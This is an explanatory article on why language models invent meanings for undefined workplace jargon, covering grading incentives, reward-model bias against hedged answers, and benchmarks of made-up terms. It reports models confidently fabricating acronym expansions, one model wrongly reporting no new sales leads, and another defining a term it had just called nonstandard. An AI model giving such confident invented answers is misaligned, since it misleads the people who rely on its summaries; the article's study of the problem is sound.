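# How language models invent meanings for unexplained workplace jargon, and how those meanings spread

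## What happens when a language model meets a term nobody has explained?

Jargon consists of the words, acronyms and names that members of a group use and that outsiders do not understand without explanation. Workplaces produce it constantly. A product gets a code name, an internal form gets a two-letter abbreviation, and a team uses an ordinary word such as "live" or "amber" to mean something specific. People rarely write the meanings down because the colleagues who read their notes already know them.

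People now give such notes to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a summary or an explanation. The model often gives an unexplained term an invented definition, one it has no source for. These definitions usually sound plausible and are sometimes right. When one is wrong, the damage depends on the setting. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that misread medical terms could leave patients with misleading summaries of their own health data. A model may have learned medical jargon from textbooks and dictionaries, but most company jargon has no such public record.

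### Where a model gets its meanings

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. The training examples come from across the internet and number in the billions or trillions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. From them the model learns many patterns, such as how sentences are structured, which words tend to appear together, and what usually follows "the capital of France is". Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. When a user types a question, and perhaps attaches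 a document, the model continues from that text. Many workplace products add retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question.

A model can therefore draw a meaning from the patterns it learned in training or from the text in front of it. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, measured the effect of both using new Korean words whose first appearance they had dated. Given a word alone, thirteen proprietary models correctly defined, on average, 34.7% of the words that predate the end of their training data and 11.1% of the words that came later. Adding one sentence of real usage raised those figures to 51.7% and 31.2%. Training and context both matter, but even with the added sentence, the models failed to correctly define about two-thirds of the newer words. Not all of these failures were invented meanings, because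 the scoring also counted half-right definitions and responses in which the model said it did not know.

Those Korean words were at least public, in news articles, video comments and community posts. A sales team's shorthand sits in emails and spreadsheets that a general model's developers have normally never had. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for company-specific AI, assumes rather than demonstrates that general models have effectively no prior knowledge of a firm's internal terminology. This probably overstates things a little, because company jargon often follows common habits. *Columbo* (2025) gives some idea of how much those habits help. It tested models on expanding abbreviated column names in data tables. They got 81.5% exactly right on a dataset from three American cities' open data portals, against 63.2% to 73.8% on four datasets from companies and science.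 The paper presumes this is because models have trained on far more public data. The comparison is rough, since the public dataset used machine-made abbreviations and the others used real ones. Still, a model that expands two-thirds of a company's column names correctly has clearly learned something useful, though its user can't easily tell which expansions are wrong.

The meaning is missing from the supplied text as well, mostly because people write for readers they know. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, borrow an idea from the psychology of language: writers leave out common ground, the knowledge they believe they share with their audience. They did not have the model in mind as a reader. The model also cannot work out the meaning from general patterns. OpenAI illustrates this limit with a pet's birthday. A model can learn spelling from enough examples because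 spelling follows rules, but a pet's birthday is arbitrary, so it cannot be inferred from other pets' birthdays. A team's decision to give a word a particular cut-off or scope is arbitrary in much the same way.

### Four kinds of unexplained term

An unexplained term can be an unknown acronym, an invented word, a familiar word with a local meaning (the meaning or scope that one document, team or community gives it), or a term that refers to nothing.

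Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, recorded the on-screen activity of five sales staff at an anonymised Fortune 500 company and asked models to spot business opportunities in it. One seller had received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed the account history and the email thread but marked both abbreviations as unknown, unsure whether FZ was a document type, a system or a step in a process. It then reported that there were no new leads to file. The researchers' own system inferred from 47 earlier interactions that FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record, and PO for purchase order. The email was therefore an instruction to file a new opportunity, which the model had reported did not exist. This is one trace, chosen by people whose company develops the remedy, so it cannot show how common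 the problem is, but it does show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it notices that a term is unknown and doesn't invent a meaning for it.

Other models invent a meaning. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned a retrieval system about their own papers. Asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem", although the initials don't match. In aeroacoustics, BVI means blade vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade makes noise as it meets the swirling air left behind by another blade. The answer then discussed monopole terms, one class of sound source, but BVI noise belongs with dipole terms, another class. The wrong expansion had carried over into the physics, and the result was consistent enough that a non-expert might well have believed it. The model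 was Mixtral 8x7B, which is small and old by current standards, and newer models may do better on this particular acronym.

A model can also interpret the same acronym differently from one session to the next. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) reports that this happened with AHU, MAT, VFD and EWT in a working system for querying the sensors of heating and ventilation equipment. The model had no glossary, and the resulting diagnostics often pointed to the wrong physical component. All four abbreviations are common in that trade, but the model had several possible meanings for each, and nothing in the question showed which one was intended.

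Invented words raise a slightly different problem, because readers can sometimes break them into parts. The Korean coinage *gapbunssa*, one of the examples in *KoAGE*, keeps one syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. A reader who fills in the missing syllables can work out most of the meaning, and even one who can't will see that the word is strange.

A familiar word with a local meaning offers no such signal. In Wu and Xiao's example, a "tank" in many gaming communities is a player who takes hits to protect the group. A business equivalent might be "qualified opportunity", the illustration used in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*. Anyone who has worked in sales will think they understand the phrase, but its practical meaning depends entirely on the firm's own criteria for what qualifies. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a Chinese-language test, also distinguishes new words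 from existing words that have taken on new meanings.

Some unexplained terms refer to nothing. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up more than 60,000 plausible but nonexistent terms to see whether models would explain them. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They kept a term only if it had no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Nonexistent terms make scoring simple because any information a model gives about them has no basis, so the only good response is to abstain or to point out that the term does not seem to exist. An everyday counterpart would be a project name that transcription software has garbled in meeting minutes.

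To a model without access to a company's documents, the company's real jargon can look much like a nonexistent term. Many genuine code names would pass Jung and Gonen's filter, because they too have no match in any public collection. This resemblance is the main reason to think that tests on nonexistent terms are relevant to office life at all. But the argument is by analogy, and the invented expressions mostly imitate terms from science, medicine, law and public events.

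The familiar word is the hardest of the four to notice. "FZ" and odd coinages are visibly unfamiliar, but "amber" has an ordinary meaning that both the model and the person checking its output will have ready, and the sentence reads smoothly with that meaning. Simple software checks do not help much, because a search for words missing from the dictionary will find "FZ" but not "amber". Researchers who collect new vocabulary face the same problem. Kim and colleagues limited their Korean collection to new forms, reasoning that one can observe when a form first appears but cannot reliably date when an old word acquires a new sense.

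### The amber client

Suppose a sales team calls a client "amber" when the client's contract lapses within 60 days. Everyone learned this rule in their first week, and nobody has since opened the onboarding page that states it. The team's weekly notes contain lines such as "Harlow is amber, call before month end" but never explain the word.

A manager in another department gives the notes to a language model and asks for a summary. The model writes that three clients are amber, meaning that they are dissatisfied and may leave. This is a sensible guess, because amber signals caution in traffic lights and project reports, and a client who calls for caution is often unhappy. A colleague preparing the quarterly review finds the sentence clear and useful and pastes it into a slide. The people who see the slide now believe that three clients have complaints, when all three may be satisfied and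 just need a renewal form.

A wrong meaning can also lead to the right action. Someone who believes that Harlow is unhappy will probably telephone Harlow, which is what was requested in the notes. If the call goes well, nobody has a reason to check what the word meant, and the error goes uncorrected.

The amber sentence is a hallucination, the usual label for a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that such statements differ from lies because they involve no intent to deceive. The label covers several different failures, which Wu and Xiao separate by what one would have to check the answer against. If the summary placed Harlow's head office in the wrong city, that would be a factual error, and anyone could look it up. If the notes gave Harlow's renewal date as 3 March and the summary gave it as 3 May,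 that would be a misreading of supplied text, and a comparison with the notes would expose it. If the notes did include the 60-day rule but the model used the everyday sense anyway, researchers would call this a knowledge conflict, because the input conflicts with the patterns the model has learned.

The amber sentence is none of these. No encyclopedia explains what this sales team means by the word, and nothing in the notes contradicts "dissatisfied", so a careful reviewer could compare the summary with the notes line by line and approve it. The reviewer could catch the error only by checking the summary against the source definition (the team's own wording of what the term means), which was never in the input.

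### From gap to reuse

For "amber" to take on a second meaning across the company, its definition must first be missing from what the model reads. The model then has to guess the meaning, and a reader has to accept the guess. Finally, somebody must copy the guess into another document, and later readers or models must reuse it as though it were the team's own definition.

Each of these links needs its own evidence, and the evidence is very uneven. Researchers have studied the gap and the guess directly and at scale, by withholding a definition and recording what the model writes. Studying acceptance means examining how readers treat confident text that they cannot easily check. Copying and reuse happen inside organisations whose documents outsiders rarely see, so the evidence is mostly indirect, such as surveys about workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient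 to repair or decipher it.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, raise the possibility that a model misusing a term could mislead people or other models that work from its output, but they did not trace any such spread. They tested whether five models could judge definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary. Most of the models caught the definitions the researchers had falsified but also rejected many correct ones. A colleague who asks a second model to check the definition on the slide may therefore get little help, especially since "amber" has no published standard behind it.

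The chain can also break at any point. In the "FZ" case it broke at the guess, because the model flagged the term and offered no meaning for anyone to copy. It could instead break at acceptance. A colleague who used to work in sales would strike out the words about dissatisfied clients on first reading, and the invented definition would not spread beyond the draft.

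## Why does a model supply a definition instead of saying it does not know?

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of not knowing or a question about where the acronym came from. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and gives the most developed explanation of it. The article, published in *Nature*, revises the 2025 paper from OpenAI, where three of the four authors work or have worked.

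"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. It supports the first claim with a mathematical proof about a simplified setting, and the second mostly with an argument about incentives, along with some experiments.

### Writing text and judging text

Some hallucinations come from falsehoods in the training data, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model can be expected to make errors even if all its training data is true. Their proof compares writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that is good at writing valid statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above some cut-off. So if many of these judgments are wrong, the model must also make many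 errors when it writes.

To put this in numbers, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Let err be the probability that the model produces a text from E. Then give the judge a test in which half the items are valid texts of the kind found in the training data and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

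err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and how often those texts really occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones.

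Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday is missing from a model's training data but the model has to name a date, so it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the judge's test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true rate, 364/365, is slightly higher.

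The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. The writer produces each error above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writer's error rate as to the judge's. Below the cut-off, the judge wrongly rejects valid texts because the model has given them too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must have gone to other texts below the cut-off, nearly all of which are errors.

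### Facts seen once and terms never seen

How often a model gets arbitrary facts wrong depends on how many of them appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. They prove that in a simplified setting, where each question has one correct answer chosen at random, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This holds even if the training data includes many examples of "I don't know".

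The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps predict a model's errors. The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to keep finding new ones, because so many single sightings suggest the list is far from complete. Similarly, many one-off facts suggest that the training data is missing many similar facts, and the model makes its errors on those. It rarely gets country capitals wrong because they appear often in the data. Later empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely supports this relationship.

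The singleton rate does not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though writers mention books and articles many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Extending the result to workplace jargon is an inference, but a fairly safe one for arbitrary code names and acronyms. The article's closest example to an office memo is the minutes of a town meeting, whose details may appear only once in the training data. A private term is harder still, because the model has never seen its definition. The theorem also assumes that people ask about the same mix of things that the training data covers. The article predicts even more errors when they don't, as with questions about a company's private documents.

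The inference needs qualifying, though, because the *Columbo* results suggest that much company jargon is less arbitrary than a birthday. The singleton rate also does not measure the problem with familiar words such as "amber", where the model has plenty of evidence for the wrong meaning.

Nor can pretraining alone explain the PGGB answers. All three chatbots had gone through post-training, which could have taught them to abstain.

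### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

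On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Exam boards solved a similar problem long ago by taking off points for wrong answers. A model can be scored the same way, using a threshold t, the confidence below which it should abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

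Suppose the model summarising the sales notes has a 40% chance of guessing the team's meaning of "amber" correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher. If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess then earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model does better to say that the notes don't define the word.

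The right threshold t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues remark that made-up acronyms do less harm than made-up elevator capacity limits. That seems right for someone who is just curious about PGGB. But a definition in a quarterly review may shape how a company treats its clients, so a stricter threshold would make sense there.

### Telling the model what an error costs

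Penalties for errors are an old idea. The article's new proposal is to state the scoring in the question itself, which the authors call an open rubric. For example, the prompt could state that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, and that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the instruction would be to give a best guess. Ordinary benchmark questions don't include such rules, which students sitting an exam normally know.

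Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy for all four models, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would drop it. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. (When there was no penalty, the researchers used a variant that picked the better of the two answers, since abstaining would have been pointless.)

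The experiment also shows that stating the penalty for an error is not enough to stop models from guessing. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Asking a model twice and comparing its answers would probably help with an acronym such as PGGB, where the model is not much more likely to produce one expansion than another and may well give two different ones. It would probably help less with "amber", since the model could easily write "dissatisfied" both times.

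The weakest part of the grading argument is the claim that leaderboards shape how models behave. Kalai and colleagues show that most major benchmarks reward guessing and that a safeguard against errors can lower a model's accuracy. They do not measure whether models keep guessing because developers pursue high scores, though this is plausible. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like real use. Their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining leave no room for a hedged answer. This gap matters for workplace jargon, because "amber may mean at risk, but the notes do not define it" would be a good line in a summary.

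### Preference training and confident answers

Hedged answers may also do badly in post-training, when developers often ask people which of two answers is better and then train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on this process, argues that human raters mark down admissions of uncertainty, so the language model learns to sound confident. The essay offers no measurements of its own.

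*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models, most of them at or near the top of a public ranking, score hedged answers. The researchers took questions with known answers and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some of the answers. A good reward model that can do the task should rank the answers in this order: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. All five instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

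Fein and colleagues greatly reduced this bias by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal activity, which suggests that developers could correct it with fairly little effort. They did not study how much of the bias passes into a language model trained with such a reward model. They also used questions with checkable answers, whereas raters often have no way to check an explanation of a team's jargon.

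Human raters may not deserve most of the blame, because a slight tilt in their choices may have grown into a much larger one in the reward models trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with reward models on several features of style, including needlessly technical wording. In a sample of the reward models' training data where only one of two answers had such wording, people had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers rewrote answers to make them more technical, the reward models favoured the technical versions much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vague wording produced a similar gap.

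That study did not look at confidence. Such a reward model might give a high score to a technical phrase like "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and a rater who had never heard of PGGB could not tell that it was wrong. The measurements of reward models are solid, but the idea that these models contribute to invented definitions is a guess.

### Recognising a name

Incentives may explain why a model tends to guess, but not why it answers one question and declines the next. Research on models' internal activity partly explains this. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Some of these patterns showed whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it could recall facts about.

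The researchers also changed whether a chat model refused to answer by manipulating these patterns. They had originally found the patterns in the base model, the version before chat training, so chat training seems to have put an existing recognition signal to a new use. The signal also interfered with the parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity to the point where the answer begins.

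This may mean that a chat model has some tendency to decline to answer, but drops it when a name seems familiar. If so, a term that seems familiar could lead the model to invent a plausible definition even when it has no facts about the term. Ferrando and colleagues studied entities such as athletes and films, so applying their finding to workplace terms is an extrapolation.

The recognition signal explanation fits the "FZ" case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 marked a strange abbreviation as unknown. "Amber" is harder to explain this way because the model knows the word, so the signal could work perfectly and still give no warning that the workplace meaning is unknown.

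Models' confidence in their answers also affects whether they abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked four models to rate their own confidence and found that the ratings helped to predict when they would abstain. Adding a measure based on the probabilities the models gave to their answers improved the predictions. For GPT-4o, however, the probability measure had an R² of only 0.153, where 1 would mean that it predicted abstention exactly, so much else also affects whether a model abstains.

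### How much current models differ

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain, although some people take the pretraining theorem to mean that they are inevitable. It also argues that making models more accurate will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that any model could find. What a private term means is one such question if the model has no access to anyone or anything that could explain it.

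If OpenAI is right, models trained in different ways could guess at very different rates, and they do. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, tests models on factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures a model's wrong answers as a share of all its responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This share is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

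Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported this guessing rate as 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these models ran at their highest or near-highest effort settings.

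Argon's guessing rate of 4% covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. It answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so it gave a wrong answer to only about 2% of all the questions.

September results from an earlier version of the test illustrate the grading argument. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 63% and a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, against 50% and 15% for Argon. GPT-6 Astra was 13 points ahead on accuracy, but it answered about 19% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 7.5% for Argon. The benchmark's own score subtracts one point for each error, which left the two almost level at 43 and 42. If each error had subtracted three points, as in the "amber" example, Argon would have won by roughly 28 to 6.

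Abstaining more often can mean fewer correct answers. Argon was 5 points less accurate on that earlier test than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Carbon, which guesses more than Argon, is 10 points more accurate than Argon. But a model can guess less and still be more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra, measured on the updated test, which suggests that such gains are easy to lose.

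This spread is good evidence that pretraining alone does not determine how much a finished model guesses, since all these models learned to predict text. It is weaker evidence that grading causes the guessing, because the companies may differ in their data and training methods as well as in the scores they care about, and the published rates are not enough to separate these causes.

Benchmarks have also changed somewhat since the mid-2025 leaderboard survey. AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, is now one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index. GPT-6.2 Astra still came second in that index, so a model that guesses a lot can rank near the top despite a penalty in one of the nine tests.

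It is also unclear how well these rates apply to workplace jargon. The benchmark's questions have public answers, and a model that declines to name an obscure legal case may still define "amber" without a caveat. Tests that use nonexistent terms, such as *PhantomBench*, are a closer match, at least for code names.

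## How often do models explain terms that do not exist?

Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models about tens of thousands of made-up terms and names. The models treated a made-up term or name as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Someone who asks a model to explain a memo is asking the second, riskier kind of question, which assumes that the terms are real.

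### How PhantomBench makes up its terms

PhantomBench contains 62,411 made-up concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", which software built from real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary. The other 25,510 are entities, the names of particular things such as festivals, elections and accidents. The software made each name by combining a phrase common in real names of the same kind with a rarer word from that category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

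The software then searched Dolma, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, books and code, for every candidate in four capitalization patterns. It rejected any candidate with at least one match, which removed 31,001 of 109,573 (28%). Jung and Gonen also removed some of the entities that repeated the same pattern too often.

A term missing from Dolma could still exist, especially since the collection stops in 2023. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for a sample of 2,260 concepts, and it flagged 4.6% of them as real. They also found 6.9% of the sample in Dolma in a slightly different form. Excluding either group changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 points. Two fluent English speakers found the made-up terms about as plausible as rare real ones, though they hardly agreed on which terms sounded plausible.

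The models answered questions about whether each concept exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Only the first kind of question allows for the possibility that the concept does not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the model abstained in each response. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

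The benchmark's score is the hallucination rate, HR:

HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

N is the number of responses and rᵢ is any one of them. The bracketed part is 1 if the response does not abstain and 0 if it does, so HR is the share of responses that do not abstain. A response abstains if it admits uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, asks for context, or makes clear that its answer is a guess. For example, "Amber may mean at risk, but the notes do not define it" would count as abstaining.

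### Existence and meaning

On a subset of 1,060 terms, these were the hallucination rates, in percent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
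| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely confirmed that a made-up term was real when asked directly, but it explained four in ten made-up terms when asked what they meant. The three Flash models got steadily worse on these meaning questions between versions 2.5 and 3.6. For made-up entities, the rate of explanations fell from 31.7% to 18.9% and then rose to 30.8%, so newer models did not reliably do better. Jung and Gonen did not test the Gemini 4 models, which guess much less on general factual questions and may do better here too.

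Failure rates varied widely among the six core models. Across all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B failed 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Without Gemma 3, the average rates drop to 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning, so the rate for meaning is still about double. Some of the low rates have a drawback, because the models that abstained most on made-up concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

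### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about a term's meaning fell from 22.8% in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 26.4% at 8 billion parameters to 50.9% at 70 billion, but those two models also come from different releases.

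Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly did badly on everything except the existence question. Reasoning may not be the cause, because Jung and Gonen compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in one model. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, whose rate on term meanings fell from 54.8% at low effort to 41.0% at medium. But at medium effort the model ran out of room before finishing about a fifth of those answers, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones.

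Specialist training gave mixed results. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, failed on 47.2% of questions about made-up medical terms, compared with 90.1% for a general model. BioMistral 7B did worse than its general counterpart, failing on 76.0% compared with 66.8%. The legal model SaulLM 7B did much worse than its counterpart, at 89.7% compared with 63.8%. Training a model on the language of a company's field may therefore not make it better at noticing unknown terms, and may just make it more fluent at explaining them.

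### False statements in answers that abstain

A response that abstains can still contain false information. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known aviation incident, but then described and dated a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false or nonexistent information in 11 of them (17.2%). The sample is small, but it means the hallucination rate somewhat understates how much models make up.

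A model may also swap the term for a similar one without saying so. It might respond to "deathinducing excitation", one of the made-up terms, by explaining the real death-inducing signaling complex. Everything in that answer could be true, and the reader would still come away with the wrong meaning. A model could make the same mistake with a company abbreviation that is one letter away from a public one.

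The more plausible a made-up concept looked, the more often models explained it. The correlations were weak, around 0.2, but they held in all seven models the researchers checked. Most workplace jargon would count as plausible by this standard, since people coin it from ordinary words so that colleagues can say and remember it.

### Rare terms, private terms and web search

Few people will ask a model about entermolecule chemistry, so the benchmark's value depends on whether models treat real but unfamiliar terms the same way. Jung and Gonen compared the made-up concepts with rare real ones (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates on made-up concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.31 with those on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on made-up and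 rare concepts, for instance by admitting uncertainty or suggesting a typo.

This supports the analogy with private jargon but is not conclusive. A company's code name may be rarer than any real term in the comparison, but it usually appears within a document, whereas the benchmark's questions give the model only the term.

Web search helps models handle nonexistent terms. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which can search before answering, often declined to explain made-up concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure how much searching helped.

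A search that finds nothing helps only if the system then declines to answer. In April 2025, people discovered that typing an invented saying into Google with the word "meaning" could produce an explanation from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of the results. One summary explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick someone twice. In Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the summary for "You can't golf without a fish" suggested that the fish might be the golf ball, because of its shape. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) tried other phrases and got a confident explanation on a page that also reported no results for the exact wording.

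The badger explanation is a fair reading of a new saying, but AI Overviews wrongly presented it as the established meaning of an old one. Google told Android Authority that it had since limited AI Overviews on "data voids", searches for which the web has little relevant material. That is a sensible fix for a search engine, which can show no summary, but an assistant asked to summarise a memo still has to write something about the terms in it.

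Web search can mislead a model about private terms in two ways. If the search finds nothing, the model may conclude that the term does not exist. That would be right for "entermolecule chemistry" but wrong for a genuine code name, where the model should say only that it has no definition. If the search does find something, it may be an unrelated public meaning. "FZ" and "amber" both have many public meanings, but none matches how the sales team uses them. Some organisations also cannot let a model search the web with confidential text, which Jung and Gonen note is a limit in health care and national security.

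### Questions that make no sense

A question can also combine real terms in a way that means nothing. Peter Gostev built BullshitBench to test how models respond to such questions. Its second version has 100 of them, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Three AI judges grade every answer as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports rates of clear pushback against nonsense from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. The best OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both reached 48%, and GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 2%. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, reached only 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, reached 78%. Arena concludes that developers can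 train models to object to nonsense, which fits the large jump from Claude Opus 4.1, at 43%, to the Claude models that followed it.

petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's public repository for the test, listed 156 configurations by May 2026. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added that month, pushed back clearly on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Whether this is a poor result depends on how much credit a partial challenge deserves.

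Ashita Orbis' detailed critique, *BullshitBench v2*, also mainly argues that the test rewards a style of refusal as well as the ability to spot nonsense. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer zero. About 6% of the answers in the lowest category contained explicit signs that the model had spotted the problem.

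Orbis also found that longer answers tended to score worse, because the judges look at whether the answer outweighs the objection. Reasoning made Claude's answers shorter on average and other models' answers longer. This may partly explain why extra reasoning lowered the scores of many models from other companies, although changes in length correlated only modestly with changes in score.

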